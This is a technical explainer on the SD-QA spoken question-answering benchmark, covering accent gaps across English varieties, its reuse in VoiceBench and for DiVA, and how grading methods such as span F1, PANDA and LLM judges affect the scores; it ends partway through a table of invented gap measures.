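| English | 11 | −0.92 | −0.81 |
| Arabic | 7 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| Bengali | 2 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Kiswahili | 2 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Korean | 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Only the English and Arabic values are very informative. With two varieties, a rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, so Korean's perfect score means only that the variety with fewer errors got better answers. The values for Bengali and Kiswahili aren't whole numbers, probably because two recognisers transcribed each variety and every combination counted as a separate point, but each value is still based on only two groups of speakers.

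The English correlation is more convincing. It doesn't depend on the choice of recogniser, since the US recogniser's figures give a correlation of about −0.84 for minimal answers once the three misplaced values are corrected.

Faisal and colleagues then fitted a linear mixed-effects model to estimate the overall relationship between WER and answer quality, while allowing that relationship to vary by language and region. They found no significant link. Their explanation is that even a perfect transcript does not guarantee a correct answer, though a bad one may harm it.

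Both results can be true because averaging over many questions removes most of the variation between individual ones. Suppose a system answers 370 of 1,000 written questions correctly. Recognition errors spoil 20 of these answers for speakers of one variety and 50 for speakers of another, which leaves 350 and 320. The variety with more errors does worse, and if several varieties follow the same pattern, the rank correlation is close to −1. But the system fails on 630 of the questions even with a perfect transcript, and most of its other answers remain correct despite the errors. The WER of a single recording is therefore a poor predictor of whether the system will answer it correctly, and a mixed-effects model of individual recordings has to detect a small effect among this variation.

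The model's structure makes the effect even harder to detect. The English correlation comes from differences between regions, and the model can attribute part of those differences to the regions themselves instead of to WER. The effect also varies by language, with a steep loss in Kiswahili and a slight gain in Bengali on the development set. With only five languages, this much variation makes the estimate of the overall effect very uncertain.

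A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that transcription errors are harmless. Comparing written questions with transcripts of spoken ones gives better evidence, because only the question's text changes, while the model, articles and gold answers stay the same. On the test set, replacing the written question with a transcript lowered the score in all 24 varieties on both tasks.

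## How did SD-QA become a test of speech language models?

In 2024 two groups of researchers played SD-QA's English recordings to speech language models and left out the Wikipedia passages, so the models had to answer from what they had learned in training. This made SD-QA a practical test for voice assistants, but a wrong answer can now mean either that the model misrecognized the question or that it never learned the answer.

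### From finding an answer to remembering one

The system that Faisal and colleagues tested in 2021 searched a Wikipedia article for its answers. In the 2024 version, a model receives a recording a few seconds long and generates a free-form answer, and a grader decides whether it agrees with the gold answer. This version excludes questions without a gold answer.

Chen and colleagues, who made SD-QA part of VoiceBench, argue that supplying long passages when talking to a voice assistant is often impractical. Leaving them out also makes mishearing more serious, because a model that mistakes "Dallas" for "Dulles" can no longer use the article about Dallas to correct the mistake.

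A large language model can correct some transcription errors that would have caused BERT to fail. For example, if a speaker asks what year a fire "razed" a building and the transcript has "raised", a capable model can guess the intended word. Scores from 2024 can't be compared with the F1 scores from 2021 because the task, questions and grader are different.

### DiVA

Held, Li and colleagues (2024) used SD-QA to test their speech language model, DiVA (Distilled Voice Assistant), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*. Other speech models of the time learned from many labelled tasks, such as spoken questions paired with good answers. Few such recordings exist, and Held and colleagues argue that training on them makes a model lose some of its ability with text.

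Training DiVA requires only recordings with transcripts. Meta's text model Llama 3 is given each transcript, and a separate audio component learns to turn the matching recording into input that makes Llama respond as it does to the transcript. Training pushes the component's output towards the numerical vectors that Llama uses for the transcript's words, and pushes Llama's internal state just before the first word of its reply towards the state that the transcript produces. Llama is not changed during training, so it keeps its knowledge. The recordings, about 3,500 hours of English, come from Common Voice, a project for which 93,725 volunteers around the world read sentences aloud on their own devices.

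Held and colleagues compared DiVA with SALMONN, Qwen Audio Chat and Qwen 2 Audio Instruct on the 494 of 1,000 SD-QA questions that had gold answers. They told each model to answer in one simple sentence and scored the replies with PANDA, an automatic grader of short answers designed to agree with human judgements of correctness. DiVA beat the other three models by at least five points on every accent. The lead was statistically significant in a paired bootstrap test, which resamples the questions many times to check whether the lead depends on a few of them.

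Some of the other models' failures came mostly from not following instructions, rather than from problems recognizing speech. Held and colleagues read 50 replies to questions from HeySQuAD and found that Qwen Audio transcribed the question instead of answering it in 30% of them. SALMONN did this in 8% and Qwen 2 Audio in 4%, while DiVA always followed the instruction. A model that repeats a Kenyan speaker's question word for word has recognized the speech correctly but still gets no credit on SD-QA.

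A model can outscore its rivals on every accent and still have a larger accent gap. Suppose one model scores 70 for American speakers and 50 for Nigerian ones, and another scores 40 and 38. The first is better for both groups, but its accent gap is 20 points and the second model's is only two. Held and colleagues tested whether DiVA was better than its rivals on each accent, which is useful for someone choosing a model, but not whether its accent gap was smaller. They also published the scores for each accent only as a chart, so later researchers have no exact figures to compare with.

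### The questions VoiceBench kept

Chen and colleagues removed questions that a model could not reasonably answer from memory, such as one about the population of Dallas, which keeps changing.

To choose the rest, they asked three of the strongest language models of the time, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to answer the questions. They then selected by hand the 553 questions that at least one model had answered correctly. That is more than the 494 questions with gold answers that Held and colleagues used, and more than the roughly 516 test questions that have an answer passage, so the selection probably draws on both SD-QA's development and test sets.

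The filter makes SD-QA a better test of how well models understand speech. If no model can answer a question even in writing, every accent scores zero on it, so it can't show a gap between accents. The filter probably also removed some questions with wrong or outdated gold answers, since three good models are unlikely to all match a wrong answer.

However, the filter favours well-known facts. A question about a minor politician is more likely to be missing than one about a president, because it is more likely that all three models got it wrong. Names that appear often in text are probably also easier to transcribe, and easier for a language model to guess from a garbled transcript. VoiceBench may therefore understate the accent gap for people who ask about their own town or a local singer.

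The filter also favors the models used for filtering. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions, and 40 of these are the same. If a benchmark keeps only the questions that the first model answered correctly, that model scores 60 out of 60 and the other scores 40 out of 60, although they did equally well on the full set. With three models as filters the advantage is smaller, but GPT-4o was one of them and was also tested on the benchmark, both in a cascade and in its audio version. A smaller version of GPT-4o was one of the two graders.

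### Separating knowledge from hearing

Chen and colleagues gave most systems the questions twice, once in writing and once as recordings by speakers from the United States. The written score measures how well a system answers when it doesn't have to process speech. The difference between the two scores is the text-speech gap.

The table gives their results under PANDA. The last column is the spoken score as a share of the written score. The first two systems are cascades that use Whisper, and the others are speech language models.

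| System | Written | Spoken | Text-speech gap | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with GPT-4o | 63.47 | 60.58 | 2.89 | 95% |
| Whisper with Llama 3.1 8B | 77.76 | 72.33 | 5.43 | 93% |
| DiVA | 78.30 | 62.39 | 15.91 | 80% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 55.33 | 40.14 | 15.19 | 73% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 61.66 | 41.77 | 19.89 | 68% |
| VITA | 72.69 | 31.28 | 41.41 | 43% |
| Mini-Omni | 26.04 | 23.69 | 2.35 | 91% |
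| Mini-Omni2 | 13.02 | 11.03 | 1.99 | 85% |

The cascade with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small text model, answered 430 of the 553 written questions correctly and 400 of the spoken ones. It got 153 spoken questions wrong, but it also got 123 wrong in writing, so most of its failures probably come from missing knowledge or from the grader rejecting a good answer, and have little to do with speech. VITA answered 402 written questions correctly, almost as many as Llama, but only 173 spoken ones, so its main weakness was in handling speech rather than in knowledge.

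DiVA and the Llama cascade both use the encoder from the same version of Whisper, and their eight-billion-parameter Llama models come from slightly different releases. Their scores on the written questions are less than a point apart, but the cascade scored ten points higher on the recordings. The difference must come mainly from how the sound reaches the language model. A finished transcript seems to have worked better than the vectors that DiVA's audio component produces.

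LLaMA-Omni uses the same text model as the cascade, but it scored 22 points lower even on written questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this kind of loss to the extra training that turned a text model into a speech model. Held and colleagues tried to avoid this forgetting. With recorded questions, LLaMA-Omni's score fell another 15 points, compared with five for the cascade.

A small gap between text and speech scores can mean that the model is weak at both. Mini-Omni lost only 2.35 points when questions were spoken, but it scored only 26 on text. Its text model has half a billion parameters and can answer few of the questions. Similarly, a weak model can score about the same across accents because it rarely answers any speaker correctly.

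Both cascades used the same recogniser, so the smaller loss with GPT-4o must come from the language model. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger language models handle transcription errors better. Under the second grader, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's answers), the score also fell less with GPT-4o (3.4 points) than with Llama (6.9 points). However, GPT-4o's overall score on the recordings was 60.58 under PANDA and 90.96 under the LLM judge, so comparisons within one row are safer than comparisons between rows.

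GPT-4o's audio version accepted only speech, so it has no written score. Its spoken scores, 61.12 and 89.87, are almost the same as those of the cascade with GPT-4o. So a direct speech model could match a cascade in 2024, although no openly available one did.

The written score is the same whatever accent a speaker has, so the text-speech gap could be calculated separately for each of the eleven English varieties to show how much accuracy each group loses by speaking instead of typing. If a model answers a question correctly for an Australian and incorrectly for a Kenyan, the cause cannot be that the model lacked the fact. The gaps in the table cover only the American recordings.

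### Results by accent

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the models on the recordings from all eleven varieties. Each model did about equally well for speakers from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and noticeably worse for speakers from northern India, southern India and the Philippines. Overall, the cascade with Llama handled the accents best and Mini-Omni handled them worst. The gaps between accents were larger with these real recordings than with synthetic accents.

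The speakers VoiceBench labels "United Kingdom" are almost certainly a few Scots, since SD-QA's only British speakers are from Scotland and the other ten places on the two benchmarks' lists match. A good result on this group doesn't show how well a model handles speakers from London or Liverpool.

Chen and colleagues call the Indian and Philippine accents "low-resource", which usually means that developers have little recorded speech to train on. That is a plausible cause of the difference in scores, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much Indian or Philippine speech any of the models was trained on. They also presented the accent scores as a chart and described no significance test, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference could be due to chance.

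The same three groups had the lowest minimal-answer scores on the development set in 2021, with Google's localised recognisers. The software tested in 2024 was entirely different, but the recordings come from the same collection, so the two results are not independent. Each set has only four or five speakers from each of these places. If one of them spoke indistinctly or had a poor microphone, that would have lowered the scores in both years.

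There is some evidence that the choice of speakers affects the result for Philippine English. On SD-QA's test set, which has different speakers from the development set, it scored 35.7 with Google's US recogniser. This matched the American score and was the joint highest of the eleven varieties. Southern Indian English scored 31.8, close to the bottom, so the evidence of a real accent gap is stronger for that variety.

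### Does the speech encoder explain the differences?

VITA's performance varied more between accents than that of the other models. It was also the only speech model discussed in the accent experiment that didn't use an encoder from the Whisper family, because its developers had built a new one. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that the choice of encoder is critical to how well a model handles accents.

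The idea makes sense because the encoder processes the sound first. If it represents two different words in the same way, the language model can only guess which one was spoken. Whisper's varied training recordings may also help, as Javed and colleagues suggested.

Other results from VoiceBench fit the idea. VITA did worse with children's voices and high-pitched voices, which hardly affected the other models, and it did worse than they did with background noise and echo. VITA's replies scored 2.15 out of 5 on requests that Common Voice volunteers had recorded on their own devices, and 3.21 when Chen and colleagues replaced the recordings with a clean synthetic voice. The same change raised the cascade's score only from 4.04 to 4.22.

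But all of this evidence comes from one model, VITA, which differs from the others not only in its encoder but also in its text model, its training and how the two parts are connected. Its text-speech gap of 41 points on the American recordings shows that it had trouble with speech in general. A good encoder poorly connected to the text model could produce the same pattern.

A Whisper encoder also doesn't guarantee good results. Mini-Omni has one, although a small version, and handled accents worst. Held and colleagues compared four models that all use a Whisper encoder, and DiVA was still significantly better than the others on every accent. These comparisons show that other parts of a model strongly affect how well it answers accented questions, but they provide less evidence about the size of the accent gap.

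A proper test would require retraining the same speech model with only the encoder changed, then comparing the accent gaps. Moshi, which has its own encoder, could have provided a second case, but it answered only 15% of the American recordings correctly, so its accuracy could fall by at most 15 points on another accent. Until someone runs the experiment with a capable model, the encoder is a plausible cause of VITA's problems, but its importance for accents in general is still a guess.

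### A score for a few Americans

VoiceBench's main table gives each system only one pair of SD-QA scores, both from the American recordings. SD-QA has only nine American speakers across its development and test sets, all from the south-east, so these scores are based on at most nine people.

A high SD-QA score in that table therefore doesn't measure how well a system handles Nigerian, Indian or Scottish speakers, and it is weak evidence about Americans from other regions. Two systems that both scored 80 for the American speakers would have identical results in the table even if one scored 78 for the Nigerians and the other 55.

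In this table, SD-QA is a set of short factual questions read aloud by a few people with similar accents. Because SD-QA is well known for its many varieties, a developer who reports a good "SD-QA score" from VoiceBench may give the impression of having tested a range of accents. VoiceBench's open-ended questions from Common Voice have more varied speakers, but there are only 200 of them, and they are not parallel recordings, so they can't show an accent gap.

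### Standings in December 2026

VoiceBench now ranks 40 systems and gives each a single SD-QA score. For the systems from 2024, this score is the average of the two graders' scores on the American recordings. For example, the Llama cascade's 72.33 and 68.54 average to 70.43. The table shows the eight highest SD-QA scores as of early December 2026, with each system's overall score on VoiceBench's nine parts.

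| System | Design | SD-QA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-GLM-4P7, thinking mode | speech language model | 88.57 | 88.79 |
| Ultravox-GLM-4P6 | speech language model | 84.24 | 87.05 |
| Ultravox-GLM-4P7 | speech language model | 84.15 | 88.86 |
| Ultravox v0.6 with Llama 3.3 70B | speech language model | 82.60 | 81.81 |
| Whisper with GPT-4o | cascade | 75.77 | 87.80 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | speech language model | 75.50 | 86.75 |
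| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | speech language model | 71.43 | 89.39 |
| Whisper with Llama 3.1 8B | cascade | 70.43 | 77.48 |

Speech language models have caught up since 2024, when both cascades beat every openly available speech model by more than 20 points overall. Versions of Ultravox, a family of models that connect an audio encoder to an existing text model, now hold the four best SD-QA scores. Some of Ultravox's lead probably comes from the knowledge in its newer text models, so the scores don't prove that the direct design recognizes speech better. The best cascades in the ranking still use text models from 2024, and nobody has entered a cascade with the newer ones that Ultravox uses.

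NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is first overall in the ranking but only seventh on SD-QA, one point ahead of a 2024 cascade with a small text model. It may have made more errors recognizing the questions than Ultravox did, or it may have less factual knowledge. The ranking leaves out its score on the written questions, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

Small differences in the SD-QA column should also be treated with some caution. A cascade with Llama 3.1 8B and a faster version of Whisper scored 58.23, twelve points below the same text model with the standard version. The two cascades are almost level on the other parts of VoiceBench, scoring 4.02 and 4.04 on the Common Voice questions, for instance, and 62.04 and 62.43 on a spoken multiple-choice test. A recogniser that much worse at recognising American speech should have done worse elsewhere too, so a change in how the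 answers were graded seems a more likely explanation for the gap.

The ranking does not give any of the 40 systems separate scores for the eleven varieties, so it does not show whether newer models still do worse for Indian and Philippine speakers, as the 2024 models did. A developer could check by testing a model on the other ten sets of recordings, which contain the same questions and need no new gold answers.

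## How is a spoken question's answer judged correct?

SD-QA reuses the gold answers that annotators had already marked for the written questions. A grader, usually a program, compares the system's reply to each recording with the gold answer. On VoiceBench, switching graders can change a score more than switching systems does.

### Inherited gold answers

A gold answer inherited from the written question is valid as long as the speaker asks the same thing. In English this is nearly always true, because the speakers read the question aloud. The Arabic speakers rephrased it, and even a small change can affect what counts as a full answer. Suppose the written question asks on what date a president took office, and the speaker asks in which year. "2021" fully answers the speaker but is only part of the gold answer, "20 January 2021". A language model used as a judge has the same problem if its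 prompt contains the written question instead of the speaker's wording.

Gold answers such as the population of Dallas also go out of date, because Clark and colleagues took the articles from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. VoiceBench's question filter removed many of these questions, but a question about a sporting record still has its old answer if someone has since broken the record.

Some questions come with no gold answer. In the sets with three annotators per question, the agreed label is "no answer" unless at least two of them marked an answer. The label means only that one Wikipedia article lacks the answer. This was a fair standard for the 2021 cascade, which had to use the same article. But a speech language model that answers from memory may give a correct answer that isn't in the article. The 2024 versions of the test left these questions out because they had no gold answer to check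 such a response against.

Some questions have more than one good answer. Clark and colleagues give the example "What is sugar made from?", which could be asking for a chemical formula or for the plants. Annotators also make mistakes. For a Russian question about the year the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi won his first title, two annotators correctly marked 1997 and the third marked 2001, which stood out in a long list of years. Under TyDi QA's scoring rules, a system gets full credit for matching any one of the three annotators' answers, so 2001 would count as correct.

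### Span F1

The systems of 2021 marked their answer in the article, so a program could measure how far the marked text overlapped with the gold answer. Precision is the share of the system's text that belongs to the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer that the system marked. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gold answer to "What are the types of matter?" is "solid, liquid, gas, and plasma", which is 30 characters long. If a system marks only "solid, liquid, gas" (18 characters), its precision is 1, its recall is 18/30 or 0.6, and its F1 is 0.75. Another system might start too early, at "Four states of matter are observable in everyday life", and mark 85 characters through the end of the list. Its recall is 1 because it includes the whole gold answer, but its precision is only 30/85, so its F1 is 0.52, which is lower than the score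 of the system that left out plasma.

These values are added up as credit to calculate the F1 score for the whole test. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of questions the system answered, and recall is the total credit divided by the number of questions that have an answer. About 433 of the 1,031 English test questions have a minimal answer, so a system that answers 300 questions and earns 150 credits has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.41. A correct "no answer" affects neither precision nor recall. If a system mishears an unanswerable question and answers it, its precision falls.

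People also score well below 100 on this measure. Clark and colleagues scored one annotator's English minimal answers against those of the other two and got 54.4. They consider this a pessimistic estimate of human performance, because annotators who disagree may both be right. Even so, the 2021 cascade's 33.5 on spoken English questions looks less poor compared with 54.4 than with 100.

### Exact match and word overlap

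A speech language model that answers from memory has no article in which to mark the answer, so a grader has to compare its reply with the gold answer as text. Exact match gives a point only if the two are identical, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. Word-overlap F1 uses the formula above but counts shared words instead of shared characters in a passage.

Both are fast and easy to check by hand, but they reject many good answers. In *PEDANTS*, a paper on grading short answers, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) looked at 63 cases where exact match disagreed with human graders. In about 90% of them, exact match had rejected an answer the graders accepted. For example, one question asks which New Jersey county an aviation museum is in. The gold answer is "Bergen", so exact match rejects "Bergen county, New Jersey".

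A reply can even be right without sharing any words with the gold answer. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, describes a question about which regions of India often have cyclones. The gold answer is "the East coastal regions", and a system named four states on that coast. Exact match and word-overlap F1 both gave the reply zero.

An easy remedy is to list several acceptable answers. The Chinese benchmark *TELEVAL* (2025) counts a factual reply as correct if it contains any string from such a list. This allows for longer replies, and for different spellings if the list includes them. It would also accept "It's either March 22 or March 23" if one of the two dates is on the list.

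### PANDA

PANDA, later renamed PEDANTS, is a small program trained to imitate human decisions. Li and colleagues built it to work in three steps:

1. A classifier sorts the question by type, such as "who", "when" or "where".
2. Another classifier picks the rule that applies, from a list of seven that Li and colleagues adapted from quiz competitions. One rule allows well-known aliases, one requires exact dates and numbers, and others cover replies with more or less detail than the gold answer.
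3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no decisions, weighs the question type and the rule together with the word overlap and the words themselves, and decides whether the reply is correct.

Word-overlap F1 can give the same score to an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one, as two examples from Li and colleagues show. In the first, the question is about the US president in 2023, the gold answer is "Joe Biden", and the reply is "Joseph Biden". In the second, the question asks when Biden became president, the gold answer is "Jan 20, 2021", and the reply is "2021". Both replies have an F1 of 0.5. Under its rules, PANDA should accept the first because "Joseph" is an alias for "Joe", and reject the second because the question calls for an exact date.

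PANDA needs about a minute to grade 10,000 answers on an ordinary processor. Grading them with GPT-4 took Li and colleagues 140 minutes and cost about $120. But PANDA has a small vocabulary and no factual knowledge. If "chilly" wasn't in its training data, it can't account for the word meaning much the same as "cold", and relies on counting shared words instead.

### LLM judges

VoiceBench uses GPT-4o-mini as its LLM judge. The prompt contains the written question, the reference answer and the system's reply, followed by "Is the candidate answer correct based on the question and reference answer?" The judge may output only "Yes" or "No".

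A capable judge model can recognise paraphrases and use background knowledge, such as the fact that Odisha is on India's east coast. It can also accept answers that lack detail. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted "2018" when the gold answer was "March 25, 2018". VoiceBench's prompt has no instructions for grading a reply that is half right, or one that gives the correct answer after a wrong one, so how strictly these replies are graded depends on the model.

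### Multiple choice

In multiple-choice questions, differences in wording don't affect the judgment. The system answers with the letter of an option, and a program compares that letter with the answer key. Two parts of VoiceBench use this format, but neither uses SD-QA's questions.

The multiple-choice format also tests whether a system can use its knowledge when it hears a long list of options. The recordings include the options as well as the question, so they last 19 to 24 seconds on average, compared with under five for SD-QA. DiVA, which did fairly well on SD-QA, answered 77% of the questions in one of these parts correctly when they were written but 25% when they were spoken, which is what guessing among four options would give.

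Guessing on multiple-choice questions also narrows the measured gap between accents. Suppose a system understands 80% of the questions from one group of speakers and 60% from another, answers all of those correctly and guesses the rest. With four options per question, it will score about 85% and 70%, so a 20-point gap in understanding becomes a 15-point gap in scores.

### Four replies to one question

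In VākQA, the gold answer to a question about the date of World Meteorological Day is "March twenty-three", translated from Telugu. The table shows grades for four possible English replies. In the word-overlap scores, "twenty-three" counts as one word. The verdicts for PANDA and the LLM judge are predicted from their rules and known weaknesses.

| Reply | Exact match | Word-overlap F1 | PANDA | LLM judge |
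|---|---|---|---|---|
| March twenty-three | correct | 1.00 | correct | correct |
| It is celebrated every year on March twenty-three | wrong | 0.40 | probably correct | correct |
| March 23 | wrong | 0.50 | probably wrong | correct, if the judge is good |
| March twenty-two | wrong | 0.50 | probably wrong | wrong |

Word overlap gives the wrong answer "March 23" the same score as the correct answer "March twenty-two", because each shares only "March" with the gold answer. It also scores the wrong date higher than a full sentence containing the right one. In a multiple-choice format, every correct reply would be the same letter.

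The third row is similar to a real case, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the Telugu question with "March 23". Akkiraju and colleagues had two models grade the reply from 1 to 5. Gemini gave it 5, while Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, gave it 1.

### Two graders on the same answers

Chen and colleagues graded every SD-QA answer with both PANDA and the LLM judge. The table shows the percentage of answers to spoken American questions that each grader marked correct, and the single SD-QA score in VoiceBench's ranking.

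| System | PANDA | LLM judge | Score in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with GPT-4o | 60.58 | 90.96 | 75.77 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 61.12 | 89.87 | 75.50 |
| Whisper with Llama 3.1 8B | 72.33 | 68.54 | 70.43 |
| DiVA | 62.39 | 51.72 | 57.05 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 41.77 | 29.66 | 35.71 |
| Mini-Omni | 23.69 | 4.16 | 13.92 |

The last column is the mean of the other two. For GPT-4o-Audio, (61.12 + 89.87) / 2 = 75.50.

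PANDA and the judge rank different systems first. PANDA scores the cascade with Llama almost 12 points higher than the one with GPT-4o, while the judge scores the GPT-4o cascade 22 points higher. PANDA also ranks DiVA above both GPT-4o systems. For Mini-Omni, at the low end of the table, PANDA accepted 131 of 553 answers and the judge accepted 23.

For GPT-4o, the judge's score is probably much closer to the truth than PANDA's. GPT-4o was one of the three models that VoiceBench used to filter the questions, so it should do very well on them. On the written questions, it scored 94 under the judge and 63 under PANDA. If 63 were right, GPT-4o would have failed more than a third of the questions while one of the other two models got them right, which is hard to believe. More likely, GPT-4o words its answers in a way that PANDA often rejects. Held and colleagues had told their models to reply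 in one simple sentence, which suits a grader that counts words, whereas VoiceBench gives the models only the spoken question.

The judge may also favour GPT-4o somewhat, because GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model from the same family. Researchers have found that language models tend to rate their own output more highly. For this reason, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, doesn't use the systems under test as judges. Including a gold answer in the prompt leaves less room for this bias but may not remove it.

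Chen and colleagues checked both graders against three human annotators, who graded 50 SD-QA answers from various models and agreed with one another almost perfectly. PANDA matched the annotators on 94% of the answers, and the judge matched them on 92%. These rates can't both hold for the GPT-4o cascade. If PANDA is wrong on 6% of answers and the judge on 8%, they can disagree with each other on at most 14%, but their scores for the cascade are 30 points apart, so they must have disagreed on at least 30% of its answers. The agreement rates are probably about right for some models but not for others, and 50 answers are too few to tell which.

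Averaging the two scores doesn't remove the problem, because half of a model's result then depends on its style. Neither score can exceed 100, so the version of Ultravox that leads the ranking with an average of 88.57 must have scored at least 77 under PANDA, well above GPT-4o-Audio's 61. If the judge gave both systems about 90, the difference in their PANDA scores would account for the whole 13-point lead. Readers could check this if the benchmark published both scores.

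### Do LLM judges agree with people?

Several recent studies have compared LLM judges with human graders on spoken tasks, and the better judges agreed well with the humans. *VākQA* has one of the most direct tests for question answering. Five native Telugu speakers rated 400 answers from 1 to 5, and Akkiraju and colleagues correlated each automatic method's scores with the average human rating, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Gemini reached 0.86 and Gemma-3-12B 0.81, but the smallest Gemma model reached only 0.57. Word-overlap F1 scored 0.49 and exact match 0.37. The answering systems received the questions as text, so the test measures how well the judges grade short Telugu answers, but not how well they grade replies to misheard questions.

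The choice of judge still affected the scores. When Akkiraju and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma-3-12B as the judge of Gemini's 2,001 answers, 46% of the answers got a lower score and 21% a higher one. Gemini also scored good answers lower than people did and bad answers higher. This makes the gap between a good system and a bad one look smaller, and would also shrink the measured gap between a group that gets good answers and one that gets bad ones.

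Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, asked written questions about recorded passages. They tested seven judges on 93 answers they had graded by hand, and chose one that agreed with their grades on 95% of the answers.

Judges and people agree less often on open-ended conversation, where people also disagree more with one another. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants with several people in the room, the judge agreed with human graders on 82.6% of pass-or-fail decisions, slightly more often than the humans agreed with one another (79.3%). *Audio MultiChallenge* compared six judges with people and found Cohen's kappa values between 0.77 and 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

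A judge that agrees well with people on average can still be less reliable for some languages or models. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a written test in many languages, found that agreement between judges and people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Its judges were also too lenient with the strongest models. Two of them both accepted 9% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. The variation between languages is one more reason not to compare SD-QA's Kiswahili scores with its English ones. It matters less when comparing Kenyan and Scottish English, because a system normally replies to both speakers in the same written English.

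### Can a grader create or hide an accent gap?

If the grader makes the same kinds of errors for every group of speakers, it can't create an accent gap, though it can shrink one. Let p be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. Then

measured score = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and the measured gap between groups A and B is (s − f) × (p of A − p of B). Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and a system is right 70% of the time for Australians and 60% for Nigerians. The measured scores are 64.5 and 56, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. If the system is equally good for both groups, the measured gap is zero.

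Comparing the two groups' scores is fair only if the system answers both in the same style. When a system can't make out the audio clearly, it may repeat the question to confirm it, add a warning, or offer two possibilities. An Australian might get "March twenty-three", while a Nigerian gets "I think you asked about World Meteorological Day, which is March twenty-three". Both answers are right, but their word-overlap F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.29. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time for both groups, and the grader accepts 5% of the wrong answers in each. If the grader accepts 90% of the correct answers given to Australians but only 80% of those given to Nigerians, because they are wordier, the measured scores are 64.5% and 57.5%, a seven-point gap created by the grader.

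A grader's errors can also hide a gap between groups of speakers. If the judge was right about Mini-Omni, PANDA accepted at least a fifth of that system's wrong answers. When a system often misunderstands one group and replies with short guesses, a grader this lenient inflates that group's score.

VoiceBench's results show that grading errors don't always cancel, even within one system. When the questions were spoken instead of written, DiVA lost 16 points and Qwen2-Audio lost 20 under PANDA, but under the judge DiVA lost 23 and Qwen2-Audio only 11. Which model loses more therefore depends on the grader. For the two cascades, the losses under PANDA and the judge differed by less than two points. Changing the accent usually affects a system less than switching from text to speech, so the distortion should be smaller too, but a gap of two or three points could easily come from the grader.

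Requests to repeat the question need their own grading category. If the judge can only choose "Yes" or "No", "Sorry, could you say that again?" counts the same as a confident wrong answer, although the speaker can simply try again. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a grading prompt with a third option, "not attempted", but this isn't perfectly reliable either. In a check of 100 replies to unanswerable questions, the judge and a person agreed in 84 cases on whether the system had declined to answer. Of the other 16, the judge labelled 10 as refusals when the person did not.

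Nesterenko and colleagues used simple rules to sort replies into answers, refusals and hedges before any grading. Their results suggest that harder audio can also make a system more likely to make up an answer. They gave a cascade 126 questions that the recorded passage didn't answer, and told it that it could say so. It made up an answer to 11% of them when a synthetic voice read the passage, and to 66% when a person did. The rate for the speech language model they tested changed much less, from 79% to 72%. The passage was spoken but the question was written, so a misheard question might have a different effect. A benchmark would show that effect if it reported correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each accent.

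### When the answer is spoken too

VoiceBench grades only a system's text output, even if the system can also speak. Chen and colleagues chose to grade text because some of the systems can't speak and because transcribing spoken replies could bias the scores. As a result, a system that writes the right name but pronounces it unintelligibly gets full marks.

A speech recogniser has to transcribe a spoken reply before PANDA or a text-based judge can grade it, and the recogniser makes mistakes. In the recorded passages that Nesterenko and colleagues used, Whisper transcribed Khanbaliq, an old name for Beijing, as "Can Balik". If a voice assistant correctly answered "Khanbaliq" and Whisper made the same error, exact match would reject the answer. Whether a date appears as "23" or "twenty-three" also depends on the recogniser.

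Most assistants reply in the same voice to everyone, so errors in transcribing their replies should affect all groups of speakers about equally. That would change if an assistant adapted its accent to the speaker's. A recogniser that is less accurate on Nigerian English would then make more errors in transcribing replies to Nigerians, and part of the accent gap in the benchmark's results would come from the grading.

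*TELEVAL* avoids some of this by grading a system's text and audio separately. Having a judge listen to the reply directly has worked less well so far. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, LLM judges were much more reliable with transcripts that included notes such as "[laughs]" than with the raw audio, especially for non-verbal cues. On content, the best transcript-based judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with human rankings. A transcript is therefore probably good enough for grading short factual answers, as long as a person checks the names and numbers in the replies that the grader rejects.

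## How is an accent gap measured, and when is it more than chance?

SD-QA's English part produces eleven scores for each system, one per accent. To compare how fair two systems are, researchers have to reduce those scores to one or two numbers, and the measure they choose can change which system ranks as fairer. They also have to rule out chance, because with about five speakers per accent, a gap of three or four points may come mostly from differences between individual speakers rather than between accents.

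### Gap measures on invented scores

The table gives invented percentages of correct answers for two systems. The population weights come from Faisal and colleagues: 125.6 million for the south-eastern United States, 5.5 million for Scotland, 52.6 million for Kenya and 178 million for Nigeria.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 80 |
| Scotland | 68 | 80 |
| Kenya | 74 | 70 |
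| Nigeria | 74 | 70 |
| Best minus worst | 12 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Lowest ratio to the American score | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Average, equal weights | 74 | 75 |
| Average, weighted by population | 76.0 | 73.6 |

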